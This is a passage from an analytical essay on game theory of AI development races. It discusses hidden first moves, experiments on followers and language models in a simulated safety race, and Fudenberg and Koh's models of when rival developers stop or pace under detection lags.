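Repeated dealings seem to make matters worse. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz consider players who meet repeatedly with no fixed end. They show that, for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone, a slight change in the players' beliefs can make those payoffs the only rationalisable ones. This remains true even if, after the change, the players are certain that the repeated structure of the payoffs is common knowledge.

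### How far the players reason

If an A10 considers only what B believes and what B believes A believes, it will never notice the doubt at its eleventh level. It will see its position as the same as if there were common belief that the move is hidden, and it can justify either standard. If real decision-makers stop after a few steps, only doubts within those steps, such as those held by B1 and A2, can help the leader.

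They also need some confidence in each other's reasoning. The same thresholds, two-thirds for B and one-third for A, apply when each is certain which type it faces but unsure whether that type will follow the argument through. The original chain can therefore tolerate a good deal of human error, as long as confidence doesn't fade at higher levels. The message game can't tolerate as much. With losses of 1 and 2 percent, B1 is only 67.1 percent sure that it faces A0, so a 1 percent doubt about A0's reasoning brings B1 below two-thirds and breaks the chain.

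Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, revisited Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem for players who may reason to only a limited depth, or may suspect this of each other. Even a very small suspicion leaves some types, and all the types near them, with several rationalisable actions. Their result concerns doubt about payoffs. If it also holds for doubt about observation, A's advantage would no longer be generic even in the product topology, and both standards could be stable possibilities over a range of beliefs.

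### Vague reports and additional rivals

Penta and Zuazo-Garin say that their main result extends to a follower that learns only part of what the leader did, if the new possibilities meet a somewhat stronger version of their condition on ties. The sets of actions that a chain can reach may then grow, which would weaken the predictions.

Some common kinds of report probably don't meet that condition. Suppose B might learn only that A has rejected standard C. B would still face the original two-standards problem and have no single best reply, so expecting such a report doesn't force A into any particular move, and the possibility of one can't start a chain. A satellite photograph of a data centre is often this kind of report. Everybody may conclude from it that A has moved first while learning little about A's move.

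The theorem also covers only two players. Penta and Zuazo-Garin describe extending it to more players as important but more challenging, because information could flow in many more ways. If A, B and a third developer, D, move in a known order, B may or may not see A's choice, and D may or may not see each of the other two. That makes eight possible patterns instead of two. D might also infer A's choice from B's, and B would have to consider what D will conclude from seeing B's choice. Several companies and at least two governments are competing over advanced AI, so anyone arguing about just two of them has to assume that the others' choices don't change what those two stand to gain.

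## Experiments on moving first without being seen

Unlike a theorem, an experiment can show whether people treat an unseen first move as an advantage. Most of the experiments below were designed to answer other questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about higher-order doubt.

### An unseen first move in the Battle of the Sexes

The best-known evidence that order alone matters comes from *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993). When both players chose at the same time, 62 percent of row players and 65 percent of column players picked their preferred action. When the row player moved first, and the column player knew this but couldn't see the move, 88 percent of row players and only 30 percent of column players did so.

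If we pair these players at random, the row player's preferred outcome occurs 22 percent of the time when both move at the same time and 62 percent of the time when the row player moves first. With the payoffs of the two-standards game, the same behaviour would raise the first mover's average payoff from about 1.4 to 2.5. The second mover would get about 1.4 either way, because it yields more often but ends up with incompatible products less often.

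This is roughly what Kreps reported from his classroom, and it fits Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theorem. It also fits a much simpler explanation, which is that the first mover's preferred outcome may be a *focal point*, an outcome that players settle on because something makes it stand out. Two strangers could easily both think of the rule "whoever goes first gets their way."

Another part of the same experiment, in which one player could take a sure payoff instead of playing the game, supports this reading. In theory, turning down the sure payoff signals that the player expects to do better in the game, so the rival should give way. Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for this idea and concluded that the option also influenced play by making one player stand out.

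Capra and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller that supports the same conclusion. In one treatment, the first player's opening choice cost nothing and only determined which coordination game the two would play. Players were still significantly more likely to coordinate on the first player's favourite equilibrium, whichever game they played.

### Followers who get a noisy report

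In an earlier experiment, Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim that slight noise destroys the leader's advantage. Their payoffs, in German marks, were close to Bagwell's.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or false report of that choice on the outside. The follower read the report and chose before opening the envelope. Players knew the error rate and never met the same opponent twice.

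| Reports that were wrong | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 percent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction fits the first round at 10 percent noise fairly well, but it fails once players have some experience. Followers simply believed what they read. Across the noisy treatments, followers who received an "s" played C in only 16 of 212 cases. If followers always act on the report, a leader facing 10 percent noise earns 4.48 marks on average from S and 3.52 from C, so leaders had good reason to learn to play S. (Huck and Müller suspect that the leaders whose moves were perfectly visible became bored and started experimenting.)

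This result supports the first step of the infection argument, which relies on followers responding to what they see. But every follower in the experiment received a report, so the results don't show what a follower does with no information.

### Virtual observability

The economist Colin Camerer suggested in 1997 that knowing others have already moved is "cognitively similar to having observed what they did". This idea, *virtual observability*, concerns how people think about an earlier move, so unlike a focal point, it can apply even when a game doesn't have several equilibria to choose between.

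Weber, Camerer and Knez, in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, pointed out that earlier experiments couldn't separate the two, because knowing who moved first could always help players pick the first mover's favourite equilibrium. They therefore used an ultimatum game and a weak-link game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The weak-link game is a stag hunt for three players, so the first mover and the others want the same equilibrium.

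In the 1996 working paper, the three economists reported that the order of unseen moves affected both games "only weakly", though they thought the pattern fit virtual observability better than a rule that the first mover gets its way. Capra and colleagues report that offers in the ultimatum game were almost the same whether the proposer moved before, after or at the same time as the responder.

Even the weak-link result is doubtful. When other researchers repeated that game with random rematching, so that the same person did not necessarily go first each time, the effect of timing disappeared. They found no effect in a simpler version either.

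Capra and colleagues then tested a bolder form of the idea. The original rule only selects among the equilibria of the hidden game, so it predicts no effect of timing when there is just one. Their *general virtual observability* drops this restriction:

1. The first mover wrongly believes that the second mover will see its action and make a best reply.
2. The first mover chooses the action that is best for it given that belief, which is its Stackelberg action.
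3. The second mover, who has seen nothing, correctly predicts this choice.
4. The second mover makes its best reply to the choice it has predicted.

These players closely resemble A0 and B1, the first two types in the infection argument. Higher-order doubt also covers types much further up the chain, such as A10, which is certain that B can't see its move. Under general virtual observability, the leader mistakenly believes that its hidden action influences somebody, a belief that higher-order doubt doesn't require.

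Capra and colleagues recruited 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California in late 2025. Each played four games once and learned the results only at the end. Two of the games were versions of the *Traveler's Dilemma*, in which two travellers claim compensation for identical damaged antiques. Each could claim between $4 and $8, in steps of 50 cents. Both received the lower claim, but the traveller who made it got an extra $1 and the other lost $1. If the claims were equal, there was no reward or penalty. Whenever one traveller claimed more than $4, the other could earn the most by claiming 50 cents less, so the only equilibrium was for both to claim $4.

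A first mover who thinks the other traveller will see its claim should expect to be undercut by 50 cents on any claim above $4, and so to receive its own claim minus $1.50. Its best claim is therefore $8, which would bring it $6.50, and the second mover should then claim $7.50, but participants did not play this way.

| | Average claim | Share claiming $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | $5.94 | 26% |
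| First mover | $5.57 | 37% |
| Second mover | $6.14 | 15% |

First movers claimed less than second movers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.039). Capra and colleagues suggest that going first makes people think harder about strategy. They cite a 2016 hide-and-seek experiment by Stefan Penczynski, in which first movers also reasoned in a more sophisticated way.

The comparison with simultaneous play is less reliable. First movers claimed an average of 27 cents less than the same people did when both players chose at once (p = 0.041). But that p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a fall as evidence of an effect, whereas general virtual observability predicted a rise. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

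Higher-order doubt doesn't explain the fall either. A chain of beliefs in this game would start with a leader that claims $8 because it expects to be seen. The next type would claim $7.50, the one after $7, and so on down to $4. Doubt could therefore push claims above the equilibrium, but it gives a first mover no reason to claim less than in simultaneous play.

The other two games were versions of a *trust game*. An investor with $4 decides how much to pass to a trustee, who receives three times that amount. The trustee decides how much to send back without seeing the investment. If the trustee sends back less than twice what the investor passed, the transfer fails and each ends up with $2. An investor who moves first and feels observed should pass all $4, because a trustee who could see this would return enough for the transfer to succeed. If the trustee moves first, both should send nothing.

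The order of moves made no detectable difference. Investors passed $1.94 on average when they went first and $1.98 when they went second. Trustees returned $5.52 on average when the investor went first and $5.37 when the trustee went first. Capra and colleagues think concerns about fairness may have masked any effect of timing, as Weber and colleagues had suggested for the ultimatum game. This is plausible, since trustees sent back far more than the minimum. That possibility makes the game a weak test, because the original rule also predicts no difference.

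Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence of a first-mover effect in games like the Battle of the Sexes. In other games, the effect is small, absent, or in an unexpected direction. Capra and colleagues mention a 1998 study by Werner Güth and colleagues that found no effect of timing in games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out bad actions.

### Telling the explanations apart

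In the two-standards game, focal points, virtual observability and higher-order doubt all lead players to standard A, so repeating Cooper and colleagues' experiment with more people would not show which of them explains the players' choices. One of the earlier games with three standards would be a better test.

| | B adopts standard A | B adopts standard B | B adopts standard C |
|---|---|---|---|
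| **A adopts standard A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts standard B** | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts standard C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose A moves first and B sees nothing. Applied to these payoffs, each explanation predicts a different standard:

- **Standard A**, if A acts as though B could see it. A then expects B to match, which makes standard A worth 4, and B predicts this and matches.
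- **Standard B**, if the players have a distant higher-order doubt, as the infection argument showed earlier for this game.
- **Standard C**, if players give the first mover its favourite equilibrium. Only standards B and C are equilibria of the static game, and A prefers C.

The original version of virtual observability predicts no effect of timing here, because both adopting standard A isn't an equilibrium.

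Even if leaders chose standard A, some might have done so because they didn't believe the experimenter's promise of secrecy. A leader who suspects that its move will leak has an ordinary reason to choose standard A. The experimenter should therefore ask players what they think their rivals can see, and what they think their rivals believe about this. The experimenter could also copy Penczynski's design, which put participants in teams of two and let each member send the other a suggested decision with reasons. Such messages could help distinguish leaders who expect a leak ("they'll know what we did") from leaders who expect rivals to defer to whoever moves first ("we're first, so they'll let us have it").

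A second test could deliberately create higher-order doubt, using the game with lost messages. Suppose B has a 40 percent chance of seeing A's move. Otherwise, computers exchange notices and confirmations until one is lost, with a quarter of confirmations lost. If half of notices are also lost, standard A is the only rationalisable choice for every type of A and every B that can't see the move. If only a quarter of notices are lost, the chain breaks at B1, and standard B becomes rationalisable for everyone except an A that has received no notice.

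The experimenter could announce these odds and compare how often players who can't rely on a leak choose standard A. If they choose it more often at the higher loss rate, that would be evidence for higher-order doubt, since neither a focal point nor virtual observability obviously explains the difference. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the theory permits standard A in both cases. High loss rates would also end most exchanges after a few messages, so participants wouldn't have to follow a hundred levels of belief.

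### AI races with people and with language models

Two experiments from 2026 used games about AI to study the choice between speed and safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of online participants played rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, both companies simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

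The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points. If it had developed unsafely, it might then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned, a risk the loser didn't face. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

Before each choice, the screen showed participants both companies' last actions, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. A comparison planned in advance found no difference between the two higher levels. How much risk people accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

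The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rivals' choices. If a participant had just played safe and the gap in the race was average, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed statistical model, when both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind went with 34 percent higher odds of an unsafe choice, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. But the estimate reverses for participants who had just chosen unsafe development, and it loses statistical significance if the model leaves out first-round choices. The experimenters looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect.

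Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models and compared 420 of the models' two-player records with 340 from the human experiment. Again, both players saw the same information and chose without seeing each other's current move. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

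The rival's last action best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the companies best predicted those of GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described a company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, leaders chose it more often (63 percent) than companies in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues think the order may have reversed because unsafe choices move a company forward, so the leaders include more companies that were already playing unsafely. This also makes the human results harder to interpret.

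Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Their main check used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. A model can therefore make a series of choices that looks sensible even when it gets the state of the race wrong.

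Neither experiment tests uncertainty about whether moves are observed. Neither company moves first within a round, and both know that neither can see the other's choice. After the round, both see everything and know that the other does too. The payoffs are also unsuited to testing the leader's advantage, because unsafe development is better in any single round whatever the rival does.

An experiment that tests moving first without being seen would need a race with Chicken payoffs, in which one company commits to its whole plan before its rival chooses. The experimenter would hide later progress, reveal the plan only some of the time, and vary what each company is told about what the other can see. Language models would be cheap participants, and a prompt could state what each company believes about the other, what it thinks the other believes about it, and so on. The experimenter would first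 have to check that the models can keep track of these beliefs, which is probably harder than keeping track of who is ahead.

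## Races that unfold over time

In all the games so far, each developer makes one choice and cannot change it. A real AI project goes on for years, and a developer can slow down, speed up or give up as it learns what its rival is doing. The rival may well find out about a move eventually, so what matters is the *detection lag*, the time between one side's change of course and the other side learning of it.

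### Head starts and leapfrogging

Economists studied information lags in patent races long before anyone studied them in AI races. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues considered two firms whose chance of making a discovery rises with the time they have already spent on research. One firm alone could expect a profit, but if both kept going until one won, each would expect a loss.

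Suppose firm 1 starts slightly earlier. If both firms continue, firm 1 is the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against an active rival. Firm 2 hasn't reached that point, so it has to quit. Because firm 2 can foresee this, it drops out at the beginning, however small firm 1's head start.

This argument fails if firm 2 can overtake. When each firm learns about the other's research effort only after a lag, the firm behind can speed up and pass the leader before the leader responds. Fudenberg and colleagues found that nearly level firms then compete hard, while a firm that falls far enough behind drops out. As the lag shrinks to zero, a tiny head start becomes decisive again. The leader's advantage here comes from seeing what its rival does, unlike in a Stackelberg model, where the leader benefits from being observed.

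More information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. One likely reason is that only a team that knows its rival is just ahead can tell that a small cut in safety would win the race. According to Fudenberg and Koh, a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studies how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

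In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses only once, so it can't use what it learns to reward a rival's restraint. Firms that meet repeatedly can respond to what their rivals did earlier. In *Strategic R&D Investment Under Uncertainty*, the threat of retaliation can keep firms from rushing to invest, but they still rush when news of a rival's investment takes a long time to arrive.

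### When to stop a dangerous race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said that they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote these remarks and ask why firms with such preferences might still fail to stop. Their model has two firms, A and B, and these rules:

- Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops, and it can't start again.
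- A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.
- While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike at a rate λ per year, which depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
- Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they go on earning profits from what they have built.

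Suppose the firms are level at time *t*, and let *m*(*t*) be the proportional rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits while its rival makes no progress. If a firm works for a moment longer, it raises all its future profits at the rate *m*(*t*) but risks losing them all at the rate λ(*t*). The stopping threshold, τᴿ, is the first time at which *m*(*t*) ≤ λ(*t*).

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and their rationality is common knowledge, neither firm ever goes past this threshold. The proof works backward:

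1. Suppose A has already stopped and B reaches τᴿ. Further progress would now risk more than it adds, so B stops.
2. Suppose both firms reach τᴿ and A stops. B sees this and, by the first step, stops too. A then keeps its current profits with no further risk.
3. If A continued instead, the best it could hope for is that B stands still while A advances alone. By the definition of the threshold, even this is worse than stopping.

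The argument also needs some conditions on profits and risk, for example that once the danger outweighs the gain, it continues to do so.

The threshold can come alarmingly late. In one of the paper's examples, the firms divide a prize, and each firm's progress increases both the prize it competes for and its share. With parameter values from the paper's graphs, a firm that is level with its rival raises its profits at a rate of 0.8 by advancing alone. The larger prize contributes 0.3 of this, and the share it takes from its rival contributes 0.5. The disaster rate is 0.2e^(0.4*t*), which reaches 0.8 at *t* = 3.5. By then, the chance that a disaster has already happened is 78 percent.

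If the firms could agree to advance together and stop together, neither would gain any share. They would stop when the disaster rate reached 0.3, at *t* = 1.0, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. No equilibrium stops that early. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a lower limit on the equilibrium stopping time, which is when a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. In this example the limit is *t* = 1.9, with a 44 percent chance of disaster. Perfect observation therefore keeps the race from going on for ever, but the race still lasts longer than both firms would like.

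Stopping first is also no advantage. In some equilibria, one firm stops before the threshold and the other continues a little longer. The second firm ends up with better technology and does at least as well as its rival, so each firm would rather stop second.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag. Fudenberg and Koh write ω for the rate of detection, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is never false, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without the news getting through. If a firm stops first, its rival keeps advancing during the lag, so the rival pulls ahead and the risk of disaster continues.

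Some illustrative numbers show how this changes the decision. Let a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 a year with its own progress (α) and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's (β). The disaster rate (λ) is 1 a year and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 (*r*). Since 1 is greater than 0.5, the race has already passed the threshold, and each firm wants to stop if its rival will. The outcomes have these values, measured in years of current profits:

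| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 3.33 |
| Both race for ever | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 0.95 |
| One stops and the other never notices | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.65 |

A firm that stops first starts with the prospect of 0.65 and moves towards 3.33 as detection gets faster. Stopping first beats racing for ever if

ω > *r*α/(λ − α + β),

which is 0.2 here, or an average lag of less than five years. If the lag is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. There is still another equilibrium in which both stop at once, so slow news makes ruin possible without making it inevitable.

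Five years is a long time not to notice that a rival has stopped, and this example assumes an extremely high disaster rate. If all four rates were ten times lower, the cut-off would be 50 years. The formula implies that firms need less transparency when the technology is more dangerous, because danger reduces the value of an endless race more than it reduces the value of stopping first. In this model, slow detection alone should rarely prevent two firms from stopping if they fully trust each other to be rational.

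When the lag is below the cut-off, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each still prefers to stop second, so they may race past the threshold for a while, each hoping the other will stop first. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*. It is short when detection is fast, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only the ground it covers during the lag, which lasts 1/ω on average. Meanwhile, both firms lose a fixed proportion of what they have with every additional moment of joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot past τᴿ is at most of order 1/ω, so it shrinks to zero as detection becomes instant.

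Their bound is rather generous. With the numbers above, it applies only if the average lag is shorter than 17 days. It allows an expected overshoot of up to five and a half months if the average lag is one week, and up to 15 days if it is one day.

### When a rival might never stop

Each firm may also worry that its rival would race no matter what happened. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but one that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. Each firm is rational with probability *p*, and the odds of this, ℓ = *p*/(1 − *p*), measure trust.

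Two rational firms could both stop racing at an agreed moment, without waiting to see whether the other does. Alternatively, one could stop first and rely on the other to follow when the news arrives. The temptation to keep racing is different in each case, so the level of trust required is different too.

If the firms plan to stop together, each is tempted to keep racing until it gets confirmation that the other has stopped. With a crazy rival, it gains by not having stopped alone. With a rational rival, it loses something by racing on during the lag. Stopping together is stable only if ℓ is at least

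ℓ₁ = (value of racing for ever − value of stopping unnoticed) / (value of both stopping − value of waiting for confirmation).

If neither firm is due to stop, a firm that considers going first compares the gamble with racing for ever. It gains from the gamble only if ℓ is above

ℓ₂ = (value of racing for ever − value of stopping unnoticed) / (value of stopping first − value of racing for ever).

In the second formula, the value of stopping first assumes a rational rival that follows once it hears the news. When ℓ₁ is smaller than ℓ₂, there are three zones of trust:

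- **Below ℓ₁**, both firms race for ever in every equilibrium.
- **Between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂**, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
- **Above ℓ₂**, the probability that two rational firms race for ever is at most (ℓ₂/ℓ)².

Faster detection raises ℓ₁, the trust firms need to stop together, because a firm that waits for confirmation gets it sooner, which makes waiting more attractive. It also lowers ℓ₂, the trust a firm needs to go first, because the response comes sooner.

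Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and each firm thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is rational. The table gives the expected value of four plans for a firm. A rational rival stops immediately in the first two columns of values, and races until it learns that the firm has stopped in the last two.

| Average lag | Stop together | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race for ever |
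|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.18 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 3 months | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.03 | 0.95 |

With a lag of 30 months, stopping together is better than waiting, so stopping early is an equilibrium, as is racing for ever. With a lag of 12 months, each firm would rather wait for the other to stop, but neither gains by stopping first. Racing for ever is then the only equilibrium, even though the firms are better informed than at 30 months. With a lag of three months, a firm gains by stopping first, so racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium. With these payoffs, early stopping is possible only when the lag is above about 22 months or below about six.

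Even then, two rational firms may race forever. The upper bound on the probability of this is 57 percent when detection takes three months and 27 percent when it is instant.

Gradual improvements in monitoring can backfire in this way, but only within a limited range of trust. By the same formulas, and for lags of up to four years, the chance that a rival is rational must be between about 16 and 27 percent. If the chance is below about 11 percent, no speed of detection helps. If it is above 27 percent, shortening the lag never leaves racing as the only equilibrium, so partial monitoring poses little risk to two developers that each think the other is probably rational.

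Fudenberg and Koh also make an assumption that may matter more, which is that both firms know how dangerous the technology is, so neither learns anything about the danger when the other stops. In practice, a firm might. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti cite a 2021 study by Krieger, who found that drug companies that saw a rival leave a research race were more likely to end their own projects if they used similar technology. The rival's exit reduced their risk of being beaten, but it also suggested that the technology didn't work. An AI developer that stopped for safety reasons might similarly persuade a rival to stop, which would make stopping first more attractive than it is in the model.

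The model also assumes that all risk disappears once both firms stop. If the technology they have already built remains dangerous, stopping protects them only from further increases in risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case, a severe but constant danger gives the firms no reason to stop. A higher level of danger can even prolong the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

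### Pacing, and the lead a secret can buy

A firm that stops training can usually start again, so models that treat stopping as permanent may be wrong for AI developers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh instead let each of two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A *safety threshold*, which could represent progress in safety research, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

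A disaster can happen only when at least one firm's capability is above the safety threshold, and its rate depends on how far above the threshold the more advanced firm is. Pausing doesn't remove this danger immediately, but it gives safety time to catch up. The firms are *pacing* when both advance at speed *g*, the speed at which the safety threshold rises, and *racing* when both advance at speed 1.

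A firm's profits are e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's, and α is greater than β. Suppose the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever a firm is above the threshold. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) years of current profits if both pace for ever, and 1/(*r* − α + β + λ) if both race for ever. Both firms do better under mutual pacing than under mutual racing if λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β), and only then can mutual pacing be an equilibrium.

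Racing can also be an equilibrium. If B always races, B's capability determines the risk, so A would lose profits by slowing down without making the world any safer. But if A is ahead, it can pause and have a period without danger before B catches up. When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, this pause is worth the lost lead, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Both cut-offs fall as *g* rises, so faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

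All of this assumes firms can see each other's capabilities. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible, profitable or dangerous only when it is deployed.

Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, and to switch to racing forever if either sees the other break the agreement. A then races in secret. For a time *L*, B sees nothing and continues at speed *g*, so A gains ground at a rate of 1 − *g*. When B finds out, it starts racing too, but it can't go faster than A, so A keeps a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) until a disaster occurs.

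To see when this is worth doing, let α be 0.2, β 0.1, *r* 0.3 and *g* one half, all measured in years. Let the disaster rate above the safety threshold be 0.075, or about a 7 percent chance of disaster each year. Pacing is worth 4.00 and racing from a level start is worth 3.64. With *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ, which is 0.225 here, racing in secret against a pacing rival is worth

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/(*r* − α + β + λ).

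The first part is what A earns from the capabilities it builds while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns from the race that follows.

| Lag | Lead gained, in years of full-speed progress | Value of racing in secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 3.80 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 3.93 |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 4.03 |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 4.18 |

Cheating becomes worthwhile when its value exceeds 4.00, at a lag of about two years and eight months. With a three-year lag, the cheater's profits during the eventual race are 16 percent higher than in a level race, which is enough to make up for the danger and the end of the agreement.

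The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the disaster rate. It is ten and a half months at a rate of 0.06 and just over six years at 0.09. Below 0.05, pacing fails at any lag because both firms would rather race. At 0.10 or above, pacing can survive any lag, since a firm wouldn't want to leave the safety threshold even if its rival never reacted. So a slight disagreement about the danger could lead two developers to very different views of how closely they need to watch each other.

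A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. For every lag, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race from the start.

### Why a firm might reveal its progress

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator who tracks it. This commitment can help even though secrecy would let a firm build up a lead, because its rival also knows that secrecy would allow this.

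In the example with a five-year lag, each firm gets 4.00 if both pace, but A would get 4.18 by racing in secret while B paces. B can work this out, so it doesn't trust A to pace, and A doesn't trust B for the same reason. Both therefore race and get 3.64 each. If both commit to showing each other their work within a year, a firm that races while the other paces gets only 3.80. Both can then pace and get 4.00 each, about 10 percent more than if both race. Being open helps a firm because its rival can see that it no longer gains from racing in secret.

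One firm's openness may not be enough to sustain pacing. The model gives both firms the same lag, but each firm's choice between pacing and cheating depends on how soon its *rival* would detect its cheating. If A reveals its progress within a year but B can hide its own for five, B would get 4.18 by cheating, and pacing fails. A would do better to make its offer conditional on a similar commitment from B. The commitment also has to bind A when A most wants to break it, so a promise to publish progress reports voluntarily would help little.

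In other kinds of race, a firm has better reasons for secrecy. In the patent race of Fudenberg and colleagues, the laggard stays in only because it might overtake its rival unnoticed, and it would have to drop out if it revealed its efforts as they happened. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, studied races in which firms keep their progress secret and found that stronger patent rights need not lead to more disclosure. However, they also cite evidence from the US patent office that competition in patent races speeds up disclosure.

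An AI developer that opens its laboratory may lack the protection that a patent gives to what its owner discloses. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's two models lets a firm learn from its rival's technology. If rivals could copy what they saw, openness would shrink the leader's lead, and the 10 percent gain in the example could easily disappear. A developer would therefore want to reveal how fast it is moving but not how it does so. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues also applies, because a rival that learns exactly how far behind it is might cut corners to catch up.

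### When the lag itself is in doubt

In both of these models, how news travels is common knowledge, as it is in the earlier models of noisy reports and leaks with known odds. The probability that a rival is crazy is also common knowledge. Neither model therefore contains the higher-order doubt about observation that Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theorem depends on.

What happens when the lag is not common knowledge is an open question. For example, two developers might both expect to notice a stop within a month, while one suspects that the other expects it to take years. Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theorem doesn't answer this question, because in their games each player chooses once from a finite list of actions. Here the firms choose when to stop or how fast to go, and each keeps learning from the fact that it hasn't yet seen the other stop.

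The infection argument suggests how doubt might work in the model with permanent stops. In the earlier example, racing for ever is worth 0.95 and stopping together is worth 3.33. Suppose it is common knowledge that both firms are rational. Both also know that news of a stop takes ten years on average to arrive, which is slow enough for an endless race to be an equilibrium. But at some level, their beliefs about each other's beliefs include a possible version of A that expects B to see a stop immediately.

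That A stops at once, because B would follow and A would get 3.33, more than it could get any other way. A type of B that expects to face this A also stops at once and gets the same payoff. So does an A that expects to face this B, even if it is certain that B won't notice its stop for years. The chain continues as it did in the one-shot stag hunt, and both firms stop. As in that game, a possible crazy type could start a chain in the opposite direction.

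The pacing model offers no such starting point. At a disaster rate of 0.075, A can still race even if it is certain that B sees its every move, because it may expect B to race regardless. In the model with permanent stops, B's best reply to a stop is always to stop as well, so A can rely on a rational B to do so. When a firm can resume at any time, its rival may see a pause and have no reason to match it. Doubt about the detection lag might therefore help two developers halt for good without helping them slow down. This is a conjecture from two examples and would need a proof.

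## What reporting laws and outside evaluators reveal, and to whom

If doubt about who has seen what can decide a race, a law that makes developers report their work could change who wins. Its effect depends on four questions:

1. What does the rule reveal? A developer's computing power, the abilities of its models and its decision to speed up or halt are separate facts, and a rival that knows one may still have to guess the others.
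2. Who learns it: rivals, a regulator or the public?
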